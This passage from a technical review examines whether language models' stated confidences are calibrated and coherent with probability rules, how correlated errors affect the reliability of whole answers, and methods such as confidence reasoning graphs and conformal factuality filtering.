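The abstract does not fully match the results in the body of the paper. According to the abstract, both changes make confidence more useful without restoring coherence, and common ways of reducing calibration error leave structural violations unchanged. But RLHF reduced AUROC to chance, so confidence became less useful for finding errors. Step-by-step reasoning did reduce one structural violation, cutting the average deviation from the product rule by 41%, although it barely reduced sensitivity to rewording (0.498 to 0.488).

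There is little evidence for either version. The published standard errors for the second two-step rule imply that it was tested on only 14 to 40 questions per model. If the product rule was tested on the same questions, the 15% increase could easily be due to chance, and the 41% decrease is about two standard errors. The RLHF comparison is also hard to interpret because the text identifies the original model as Llama 3.1, but the appendix lists its scores under Llama 3.3. C1's product rule also penalizes some coherent models, so step-by-step reasoning may have improved the score by correcting wrong first answers.

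### Ten questions about the same item

A test can avoid C1's problem by using rules that follow from the wording of the questions alone. Li, He and Li (2026) did this in *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* with 160 items, each with exactly one of three labels. In 100 items, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it decides whether passages from a medical study support a positive, negative or inconclusive answer to a research question.

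The researchers asked ten questions about each item. For each of the three labels X, they asked whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. The tenth question asked which label applies. They compared Jev, a "typed-decision" model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model run without its reasoning mode. They obtained Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from the first token of a yes/no answer and by asking for a number.

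The main test compares "the label is X" with "the label is not X" in 480 pairs. The two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1.

| System and readout | Average miss | Average sum | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.054 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.736 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 1.054 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |

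If a probability above 0.5 counts as "yes", a program that acts on Qwen's first-token probabilities would reject both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs.

Each pair of probabilities should add up to 1. Qwen's pairs were off by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's, but their average error was almost twice as large, because 70% of Qwen's stated probabilities were either 0.95 or 0.05. A pair with one of each adds up to exactly 1, but a pair with 0.95 for both is off by 0.9.

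Greater confidence does not fully explain Jev's advantage over Qwen's first-token readout. On the 253 pairs where both gave a similar probability to "the label is X", Jev's probabilities for the statement and its negation missed a sum of 1 by 0.028, and Qwen's by 0.257. Jev's violations were concentrated on items where it was unsure, while Qwen's first-token violations were about as large when it was confident. For the label meaning that one sentence follows from another, Qwen's first-token readout gave an average probability of 0.11 to the label and only 0.42 to its negation.

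### The noise floor

Jev returns slightly different numbers when asked the same question twice, so even a coherent version of it would miss the negation rule by a little. Li, He and Li estimated how much by asking every question twice. Let *s* and *n* be the probabilities of a statement and its negation, with 0 and 1 marking the two rounds. The noise floor is the average over all pairs of

$$\frac{\left|(s_0-s_1)+(n_0-n_1)\right|}{\sqrt2}$$

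Suppose Jev gives 0.70 and 0.35 in the first round and 0.72 and 0.34 in the second. The sums are 1.05 and 1.06, which differ by 0.01. The difference between two independent random errors is typically √2 times as large as one of them, so the error in each sum is about 0.01/√2, or 0.007. The violation of 0.05 is far larger, so noise is unlikely to explain it.

Over all pairs, Jev's noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of its average violation. Qwen's first-token readout had a noise floor of 0.006 on the 20 items the researchers repeated.

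### Errors in opposite directions

The two readouts from the same Qwen model erred in opposite directions. We can trace these errors to particular questions without knowing the right labels. Each item has exactly one correct label, so across the 480 pairs, 160 of the statements "the label is X" are true and 320 of their negations are true. Multiplying the published averages by 480 gives the totals that the confidences imply.

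| System and readout | "The label is X" (160 true) | "The label is not X" (320 true) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 183 | 323 |
| Qwen, first token | 114 | 239 |
| Qwen, stated | 164 | 342 |

Jev gives too much probability to single labels and almost exactly the right amount to negations. Qwen's stated probabilities are about right for single labels but too high for negations, so the probabilities of a label and its negation have as high an average sum as Jev's. Qwen's first-token probabilities are too low for both kinds of statement, especially negations. The word "not" is probably not the main cause of the low probabilities for negations, because Qwen gave even less probability to "the label is either Y or Z", which means the same as the negation.

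These errors are failures of both coherence and global calibration, and the researchers can measure them without an answer key because the number of true statements is fixed. Jev's three separate yes/no probabilities added up to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. The probabilities it gives for "which label applies?" always add up to 1, so the excess would not show up there. For the same label, the two kinds of question gave probabilities that differed by 0.091 on average. A program should not apply a threshold chosen for one kind of question to the other.

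The noise floor measures only how much answers vary when an identical question is repeated. Jev's probabilities for the same event differed by 0.060 on average between the wordings "not X" and "either Y or Z", about as much as its violation of the negation rule. Some of that violation may therefore come from a general sensitivity to wording. The study did not include ordinary paraphrases, which could have measured this sensitivity.

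### The law of total probability in seven frontier models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated wording from incoherence by asking questions in several versions. The study tests the law of total probability, the rule that C1's two-step tests should have used. One item gives newspapers' reports about whether a textile plant will close, along with each paper's record of accuracy. A model first estimates the chance that the plant will close. In separate chats, it estimates how likely one paper is to be careful or careless, and how likely the plant is to close in each case. The correct answers fit together:

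$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307$$

The residual is the log-odds of the model's direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer calculated from its other four numbers. A residual of 0 means the two agree. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 percentage points between them.

Other items involve machine faults or claims made up of several linked facts. Some state every probability, while others use words such as "usually", so the model must choose its own numbers. Potash left out items whose true probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, because the rule holds almost automatically near the extremes. The main comparison covers 90 items and seven models that reasoned before answering.

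A model could have a large residual because its answers change with the wording, or because its answers to related questions disagree with each other under every wording. To tell which, Potash worded the questions for some items in three ways, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…". For example, if an item's residuals were 0.3, −0.3 and 0, they would average 0 and look like wording noise. If they were 0.3 all three times, the incoherence would be persistent.

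Let $r_{ik}$ be the residual for item *i* in wording *k*, and $\bar r_i$ the item's average over the three wordings. The noise variance is the average variance within an item:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_i \operatorname{var}_k(r_{ik})$$

The persistent residual is then

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}}$$

or zero if the difference is negative. The subtraction is necessary because an average of three noisy residuals is rarely exactly zero, even for a coherent model. Its expected square is a third of the noise variance.

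| Model | Mean size of residual | Wording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.49 |
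| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.40 |

For the two most coherent models, direct answers differed from calculated ones by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but more of Gemini's persists across wordings. Averaging over several wordings should therefore reduce GLM's residual more than Gemini's, although their intervals overlap.

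The persistent residual squares violations before averaging them, so large violations count for more. DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its mean residual because the model was almost exactly coherent on most items but far off on a few.

A fixed correction would not help much, because the persistent differences between a model's direct and calculated answers mostly varied in direction from item to item. The small overall bias also varied by model. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its calculated ones, while Gemini's tended to be lower.

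On items that had a single uncertain cause and stated every probability, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. Residuals were largest for claims that combined several facts and were described in words, ranging from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer, and DeepSeek used about 16,900. When rewording a question changed how long a model reasoned, its residual did not change consistently.

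### Why larger residuals go with larger errors

Potash could also calculate each direct answer's error, meaning its distance from the true probability. In every model, items with larger residuals tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error on items with residuals above 0.5 was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as on items with residuals of at most 0.1. A user could therefore use residuals to find doubtful answers without knowing the true probabilities.

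Part of this relation is arithmetic. If the direct answer and the calculated answer are 0.5 apart, they can't both be within 0.2 of the truth. In general, the residual can't be larger than the two errors combined:

$$|r|\le|\text{error of direct answer}|+|\text{error of calculated answer}|$$

Arithmetic alone can produce a sizable correlation. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation between the residual and the direct answer's error would be about 0.37. The observed correlations are somewhat higher, perhaps because difficult items increase both errors. Even if arithmetic explained the whole correlation, a large residual would still be a valid warning that the direct answer may be wrong, but we shouldn't take the correlation as evidence that incoherence causes mistakes.

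A small residual is weaker evidence, because both answers can be wrong by the same amount. We can't tell from a large residual which answer to keep. When the residual was above 0.5, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 28% of the time for Haiku.

### Separate chats and a shared conversation

The best result on the negation rule comes from GPT-5. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked it how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win particular states and combinations of states in the 2020 presidential election. They used questions that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the election, and ran GPT-5 once for each person, with that person's age, sex, education and home state in the prompt.

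| Test | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump or Biden wins a state: average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Four possible results in two states: average distance of the sum from 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "A and B" rated more likely than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |

GPT-5's prompt always contained its seven most recent questions and answers. The questionnaire began with the six questions about single states, so GPT-5's estimate of Trump's chance in Ohio was still in the prompt when it estimated Biden's. To be consistent, it only had to subtract the first estimate from 1. The people also answered these questions close together, but they did far worse than GPT-5.

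Filbry and colleagues measured how much asking related questions in a single conversation improves consistency. They asked three models about future events, such as whether a film would reach a certain rating. When the questions were asked in separate chats, the models broke each of the rules tested in more than half of the cases, with few exceptions. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. These rates count violations of any size, because even a small one allows a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

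GPT-5's near-perfect score on the negation rule therefore may not hold in separate chats. Its 18.8% error rate on combined events is also limited evidence of inconsistency, because it includes cases where GPT-5 rated the combined event only slightly more likely than one of its parts. For example, GPT-5 strongly favored Trump in Missouri, so "Trump wins Missouri and Ohio" should be nearly as likely as "Trump wins Ohio", and a small variation in its estimates can reverse their order.

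### Which rules current models satisfy

Strong models mostly satisfy the simplest rules when a question lists all the possibilities and they can reason before answering. In Potash's study, the probabilities' sum differed from 1 by a median of at most 0.02 for every model, even though each probability came from a separate chat. Models violate the same rules badly when they rate their own free-form answers one at a time, as in C1. Qwen also violates them badly when a researcher reads its first-token probabilities without letting it reason.

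Models have smaller problems with implications. "The label is X" implies "the label is not Y", since a label can't be both, and it also implies "the label is either X or Z". A model should therefore never give the first claim a higher probability than either of the others. Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen's first-token readout did so in 14.5%. C1's rate of 31% is not comparable, because a coherent model can fail C1's test.

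Models have more trouble with rules that connect several uncertain events. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models in separate chats for probabilities of the next day's stock returns. They measured the profit a bettor could guarantee with at most one contract in total. On 14 questions about one stock, this profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. When they added questions about two stocks together, even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent.

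GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 come close to satisfying the law of total probability, even when they have to infer an unstated cause. Haiku, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek violate it, and the violations persist when the questions are reworded.

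## How dependence between errors changes the reliability of a whole answer

A model's confidences in single claims can be calibrated and coherent without determining how likely a whole answer is to be right. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) checked two models' answers to 60 trivia questions against passages from Wikipedia. The passages supported 87.6% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 86.4% of those by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. But they supported every claim in 85.3% of GPT-6 Luna's answers and in only 66.8% of Llama's. GPT-6 Luna may have made fewer claims per answer, or its errors may have been concentrated in fewer answers. The comparison is rough because each model judged its own claims.

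### The range of possible joint probabilities

When ten claims each deserve a confidence of 0.9, like the earlier statements about a chemist, the probability that all ten are true (their joint probability) can vary widely.

| How the errors are related | Expected number true | Chance that all ten are true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 | 0.35 |
| All ten claims are true or all are false | 9 | 0.90 |
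| Exactly one claim is always false | 9 | 0 |

The last row describes an answer that calls each of ten equally likely suspects innocent when exactly one is guilty.

If we know only the single confidences $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the most we can say about the joint probability is that it lies between the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max\left\{0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i-(n-1)\right\}\ \le\ P(\text{all true})\ \le\ \min_i p_i$$

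The upper bound holds because the whole answer can't be more likely to be right than its least likely claim. For the lower bound, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error chances. Here that sum is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the lower bound is 1 − 1 = 0.

The bounds are close together when an answer has few claims and all of them are nearly certain. For ten claims at 0.99, the joint probability is between 0.90 and 0.99, so dependence hardly matters. For a hundred claims at 0.99, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99.

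### Correlation and the number of errors

Dependence also affects how much the number of true claims varies around its expected value. If each of *n* claims has probability *p* and the average correlation between the errors in two claims is *r*, the variance of the number of true claims is

$$np(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

Each claim adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the number of correct claims, and each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of claims adds $r\,p(1-p)$. The table gives the standard deviation for $p = 0.9$.

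| Average correlation | Ten claims (9 expected true) | A hundred claims (90 expected true) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 30.0 |

Suppose a calibrated model writes a report containing a hundred claims, each with 0.9 confidence. If its errors are independent, it would almost never get only 70 claims right, but if the correlation between errors is 0.2, that result would not be unusual. At that correlation, a hundred claims from one report measure the model's accuracy about as precisely as five independent claims would, so researchers testing calibration learn more from many separate answers than from many claims in a few answers.

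The chance that all ten claims are true depends on more than their average accuracy and the average correlation between their errors. Suppose the average accuracy is 90%. If the claims are all true or all false together in 20% of answers, and errors are independent in the rest, the correlation is 0.2 and the chance that all ten are true is 0.46. Now suppose instead that each answer has its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution (a family of distributions over values between 0 and 1), and that errors are independent within an answer. With the same average accuracy and correlation, the chance is 0.57.

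### Why errors cluster

Questions differ in difficulty, and this alone can make errors cluster. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) compared repeated answers from several classifiers built on language models. For any one prompt, the correlation between two classifiers' answers was between −0.10 and 0.15. Across prompts it reached 0.69, because a prompt that was hard for one classifier tended to be hard for the others.

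A model can remove this kind of dependence by adjusting its confidence to the difficulty. Suppose that in half of a model's answers every claim is true, and in the other half each claim has an independent 80% chance of being true. If the model gives every claim a confidence of 0.9, it is calibrated, but multiplying the confidences for ten claims gives a 35% chance that all ten are true, when the actual rate is 55%. If it gave each claim 1 in the first half and 0.8 in the second, multiplying would give the right joint probability for both. The hidden variation in accuracy is the grouping loss described earlier, and here it makes the errors correlated.

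Errors may also cause further errors. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that models were less accurate on the next fact after several wrong ones in a row, and more accurate after several correct ones. The paper treats this as error propagation, but a model that knows little about a topic would also produce runs of errors, even if no error influenced the next.

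Whatever the cause, clustering makes long answers more likely to be entirely right than they would be if errors were independent. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that errors belong to a few recurring types and that reliability therefore falls slowly with length, though its results depend on its modelling assumptions. Under the beta distribution above, a hundred claims at 0.9 have a 25% chance of all being true, compared with about 0.003% under independence. But when an answer with clustered errors does go wrong, it tends to contain many of them.

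### Joint predictive distributions

A joint predictive distribution assigns a probability to every combination of outcomes, such as the 1,024 combinations of true and false for ten claims. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, show why these joint probabilities matter with an example of two people forecasting coin tosses. One believes that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. The other believes that it always lands on the same side, and that this side has a two-thirds chance of being heads. They give the same forecast for any single toss, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 0.00002, while the second gives it one third.

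The difference can change a decision. In another of their examples, a system recommends two of four films to a viewer who is equally likely to be one of two types. The first film delights one type and bores the other, and the second film does the reverse, so each has a 50% chance of pleasing the viewer. The third and fourth films each have a 62% chance. A system that uses only each film's individual probability picks those two, and the viewer dislikes both more than 10% of the time. Picking the first two almost guarantees that the viewer enjoys one.

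The log loss of a joint prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the combination that occurred. A forecaster who knows that the ten statements about a chemist are either all true, with probability 0.9, or all false has an expected log loss of 0.33. A second forecaster who also gives each statement 0.9 but treats them as independent has an expected loss of 3.25, mostly because of the cases in which all ten are false. The two forecasters would have the same ECE, AUROC and Brier scores, since those scores use only the confidence in each statement and whether it is true.

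Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Neural Testbed* that this happens in trained systems. They trained seven kinds of small neural network on artificial two-class problems and tuned each one. The table gives four of their results, and its last two columns show the extra log loss compared with a forecaster who knows exactly how the data were generated.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Extra loss, one prediction | Extra loss, ten together |
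|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The two ensembles are identical except that the researchers added random functions to the networks of one. This barely changed the single predictions but cut the joint loss by a quarter. In a separate task, where a system repeatedly chose between options with unknown payoffs, methods with better joint predictions earned higher payoffs, while the quality of single predictions was not significantly related to performance. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, in an extreme case, predictions that are optimal one at a time lead to decisions no better than random guesses.

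These experiments show that standard measures can miss bad joint predictions. They do not show how good a language model's joint predictions are, because they tested other kinds of models on problems with only two input variables.

### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

Asking a language model for 1,024 probabilities is impractical, so a simpler approach is to ask for single confidences and combine them by a rule. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, do this to estimate whether an agent has completed its task, which models tend to overestimate when asked directly. Their method has four steps:

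1. A language model starts with the claim that the agent succeeded and splits it into smaller claims, each necessary for success and together sufficient. It also restates general claims in terms of the specific task. This continues for up to five levels.
2. The model attaches evidence from the record of the agent's work to each claim at the lowest level, and labels it as supporting the claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified.
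3. In a separate call for each lowest-level claim, a model states the probability that the claim is true.
4. A program multiplies these probabilities.

In one example, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance by opening a case, linking a survey and sending a notification, among other steps. Each claim about these steps received a confidence between 0.93 and 0.96, but multiplying these confidences gave only 0.71 for the main goal. Including claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the overall confidence to 0.58.

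If the split into claims is exact, the agent succeeded if and only if all the lowest-level claims are true, so the method estimates a joint probability. Multiplying the confidences in these claims is correct if the claims are independent given the record of the agent's work. King and colleagues call multiplying an approximation and compared it with other rules on the same graphs and confidences, using 192 attempts at office tasks and 187 at coding tasks.

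| Rule for combining the confidences | ECE, office | ECE, coding | AUROC, office | AUROC, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Lowest (upper Fréchet bound) | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The product was the best calibrated of these rules. An average does badly because nine near-certain claims can outweigh one that is probably false, even though the task fails if any claim is false.

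The product could be well calibrated even if the errors were not independent. Overconfidence in single claims makes the product too high, and errors that tend to coincide make it too low, so the two effects can cancel, but they do not always do so. When GPT-5.6 Sol built the graphs and rated the claims for a larger set of office tasks, the average product was 0.15, but the agents had succeeded 39% of the time.

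The main test used 2,094 attempts at mostly hard tasks from three benchmarks. The open model Qwen-3.8 27B had an ECE of 0.09 to 0.13 with the graphs and 0.18 to 0.49 when asked directly. The graphs did little to separate successes from failures. On SWE-bench Verified, AUROC was lower with them (0.57 against 0.66), and on the other two benchmarks it was about the same. Much of the improvement in calibration therefore came from lowering confidence in general. When King and colleagues rescaled both sets of confidences with a one-parameter correction fitted on other tasks, the graphs' advantage in ECE fell from 0.09, 0.36 and 0.30 on the three benchmarks to 0.06, 0.09 and 0.08.

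The graphs also let a user see why a confidence estimate is low. In one case, an agent entered a status that the system rejected, then corrected it and completed the task. The graph included the rejection but not the correction, so one claim received a confidence of 0.10 and the overall confidence fell to 0.08. A user who checked that claim against the record could overrule the estimate.

### False alarms in a team of agents

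The same arithmetic applies when many agents each give one answer. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Send Probabilities, Not Answers*, placed up to 32 virtual cameras in each of 260 computer-generated rooms and gave each camera's picture to a separate copy of a model that can read images. They asked every copy whether an object, such as a vase, was present. The combined answer was yes if any copy answered yes, so when the object was absent, the combined answer was right only if every copy was right.

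A single copy of Qwen3-VL-8B wrongly reported an absent object 7.0% of the time. If these false alarms were independent, a team of four would be right about absent objects roughly 75% of the time, and a team of 32 roughly 10%. The actual figures were 79.9% and 46.6%.

Chang and colleagues explain the difference with the beta distribution used above. Each question has its own false-alarm rate *f*, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the *N* copies err independently given that rate. The chance of no false alarm is then

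$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-f)^N\big]=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B* is the beta function. They fitted the two parameters to teams of four and forecast the accuracy of larger teams in 15 combinations of model, test set and team size. The forecasts missed by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 11.0 under independence. In this model, correlation slows the decline but does not stop it, because almost every question has some chance of a false alarm.

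Requiring a majority to agree prevents false alarms but misses objects that only one camera can see. Debate between the copies and a second check of each yes did not stop the decline either. Chang and colleagues got better results by having each copy send its probability of yes. Their program combined the probabilities into one score, giving a confident yes far more weight than a marginal one, and compared the score with a threshold fitted to the size of the team. With 32 cameras, accuracy on absent objects rose to 98.9%. The average of accuracy on present and absent objects rose from 73.3% to 96.6%.

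The threshold has to rise with the size of the team. In a simpler version, where the team answers yes if any copy's probability passes a threshold, the best threshold was 0.97 for four cameras and 0.9999 for 32. Keeping the four-camera threshold for the larger team lowered performance by 10.2 points.

### Two checkers that fail together

People often ask a second model to check the first, which helps less if both make the same mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) tested Jev, the typed-decision model described earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both systems decided whether a document supported each of 495 claims that people had already labelled.

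| | GPT-6 Astra right | GPT-6 Astra wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jev right | 354 | 41 |
| Jev wrong | 34 | 66 |

Of 495 claims, Jev was wrong on 100 and GPT-6 Astra on 107. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 100 × 107 / 495 = 21.6 claims. They were both wrong on 66, about three times as many.

Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that they are right. They agreed on 420 claims and were wrong on 66 of those, or 16%, not much better than Jev's 20% error rate on its own. If their errors were independent, they would have been wrong on only 6.5% of the claims they agreed on. A user who accepted a claim only when both systems approved it would still accept 24 of the 198 unsupported claims, compared with an expected 6.5 if the two approved unsupported claims independently.

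Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since a wrong label makes two correct systems look wrong together. Shared training data could also contribute. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they share a developer or an architecture, or if both are accurate overall. Combining the two most accurate models may therefore protect against errors less than their separate accuracies suggest.

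A program that combines confidences from several models can account for overlap in the models' evidence. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026), discounting shared evidence lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on all five test sets, including from 0.154 to 0.092 on the MMLU exam.

### Conformal factuality

Another approach avoids estimating the dependence between claims. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced, deletes the least certain claims from each answer until, at a rate the user chooses, every remaining claim is supported. The user sets an error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.1 for a target of 90%. The method then works as follows:

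1. Collect a model's answers to *n* calibration questions and split each answer into claims.
2. Give every claim a score that should be higher for claims more likely to be true, and have a person or a fact-checking program label each claim as supported or unsupported.
3. For each answer *i*, find $V_i$, the highest score of any unsupported claim. If the answer has none, $V_i$ is minus infinity.
4. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one in position *k* as the threshold $\hat\lambda$:

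$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\qquad \hat\lambda=V_{(k)}$$

5. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above $\hat\lambda$.

With 30 calibration answers and a target of 90%, *k* is 28, so the threshold is the third-highest of the 30 values. With a target of 97%, *k* is 31, but there are only 30 values, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and deletes everything.

The guarantee requires the new question and the calibration questions to be exchangeable, which holds if they are random draws from the same source. The new answer's *V* is then equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the order, so the probability that it is no higher than the threshold is at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − $\alpha$. When *V* is no higher than the threshold, the filter removes every unsupported claim. The argument makes no assumption about how errors within an answer are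 related, because each answer contributes a single number, so it also covers the ten statements about a chemist.

The claims can still depend on each other logically, so filtering might delete one step of a proof and keep a later step that relies on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by requiring the remaining steps to follow from one another. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), that method needs to know which claims depend on which, and this information may not be available.

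### The cost in deleted claims

In their original tests on GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on one question set while keeping most of the claims. Rehman and Yeh tested the method on agents that search Wikipedia before answering. They scored each claim by its similarity to the passages the agent had found. For each set of 60 questions, they used 30 to set the threshold and 30 to test it, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The table gives results for GPT-6 Luna on two of the three sets.

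| Questions | Target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| | 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% |
| | 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| | 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
| | 90% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 89.4% |
| | 95% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

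At the 95% target on Natural Questions, the filter left 83% of answers empty. An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. Of the non-empty answers, 89.1% were fully supported, which is below the target. This does not violate the guarantee, which covers empty answers too.

The filter deletes fewer true claims when the scores separate supported from unsupported claims well. A few unsupported claims with high scores raise the threshold for every answer, and the filter then deletes many true claims that fall below it. The filter still satisfies the guarantee when the scores are useless, but only by deleting almost every claim.

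Filtering can also leave an answer that reads badly or omits what the user asked for. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) notes that repairing the text with a language model can introduce new false claims. It proposes drawing a complete new answer from a restricted distribution instead of filtering an existing one.

### Many answers and this answer

The 90% in a conformal guarantee is an average over questions and over possible calibration sets. If half of a service's users ask about well-known people and half about obscure ones, the filter could leave fully supported answers 99% of the time for the first group and 81% for the second. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes work by Cherian and others that extends the guarantee to groups of prompts. The groups have to be specified, and the guarantee is still an average within each one.

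The success rate also depends on which calibration answers the researchers happened to draw. With a 90% target, the long-run rate for a particular threshold typically differs from 90% by about five percentage points if they drew 30 answers, and by about one if they drew 1,000. If users later ask different kinds of questions, the guarantee no longer applies.

Some methods give a weaker guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, limits the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. With a limit of 10%, every answer could contain one false claim among ten, so no answer would be entirely correct. The original method with a 90% target would allow errors in at most one answer in ten on average, but every claim in that answer could be false.

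A reader with one answer wants to know the probability that this answer is right, given everything known about it. The conformal target does not provide that, because it gives the same 90% to a filtered answer containing a single well-documented date and to one containing twenty claims that barely passed the threshold. Multiplying the confidences of the individual claims distinguishes between these two answers, but the result comes with no guarantee and can be far off when errors are related.

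## How training and questioning produce mismatched confidence

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model's confidence levels do not match the facts or one another. The best evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change the suspected cause and measure confidence again. Correlations are weaker evidence because something else may produce both the suspected cause and the mismatch.

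### Next-token training

A base model learns only to predict the next token in a large body of text, not to report its confidence. Yet Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models are often well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning (so "Paris" and "It's Paris" went together), and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

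Their explanation starts with the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. Suppose that on some questions the largest group has a 70% share but is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every answer in that group by 6/7 and of every other answer by 4/3, which would reduce the share to 60%. The loss would rise by ln(7/6) when the largest group is right and fall by ln(4/3) when it is wrong. The average change is

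$$0.6\ln\tfrac{7}{6}-0.4\ln\tfrac{4}{3}\approx-0.023$$

so the adjusted model would predict the text better. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

The other two steps are partly conjecture. The first is that training makes every improvement that is easy to learn. The second is that this adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up with each answer, whether or not it can identify the right one. The model needs this prediction because it writes one token at a time and must start making an answer more or less likely from the first token.

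If the explanation is correct, calibration should suffer when a model reasons before answering, because it cannot predict which answer the reasoning will produce. Training with a different kind of loss could also harm calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on four question sets, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, whatever their size, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When the same models reasoned step by step about maths problems, they became underconfident. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the others. If 30 of 50 samples agree on an answer, the confidence is only 0.6, even when that answer is nearly certain to be right.

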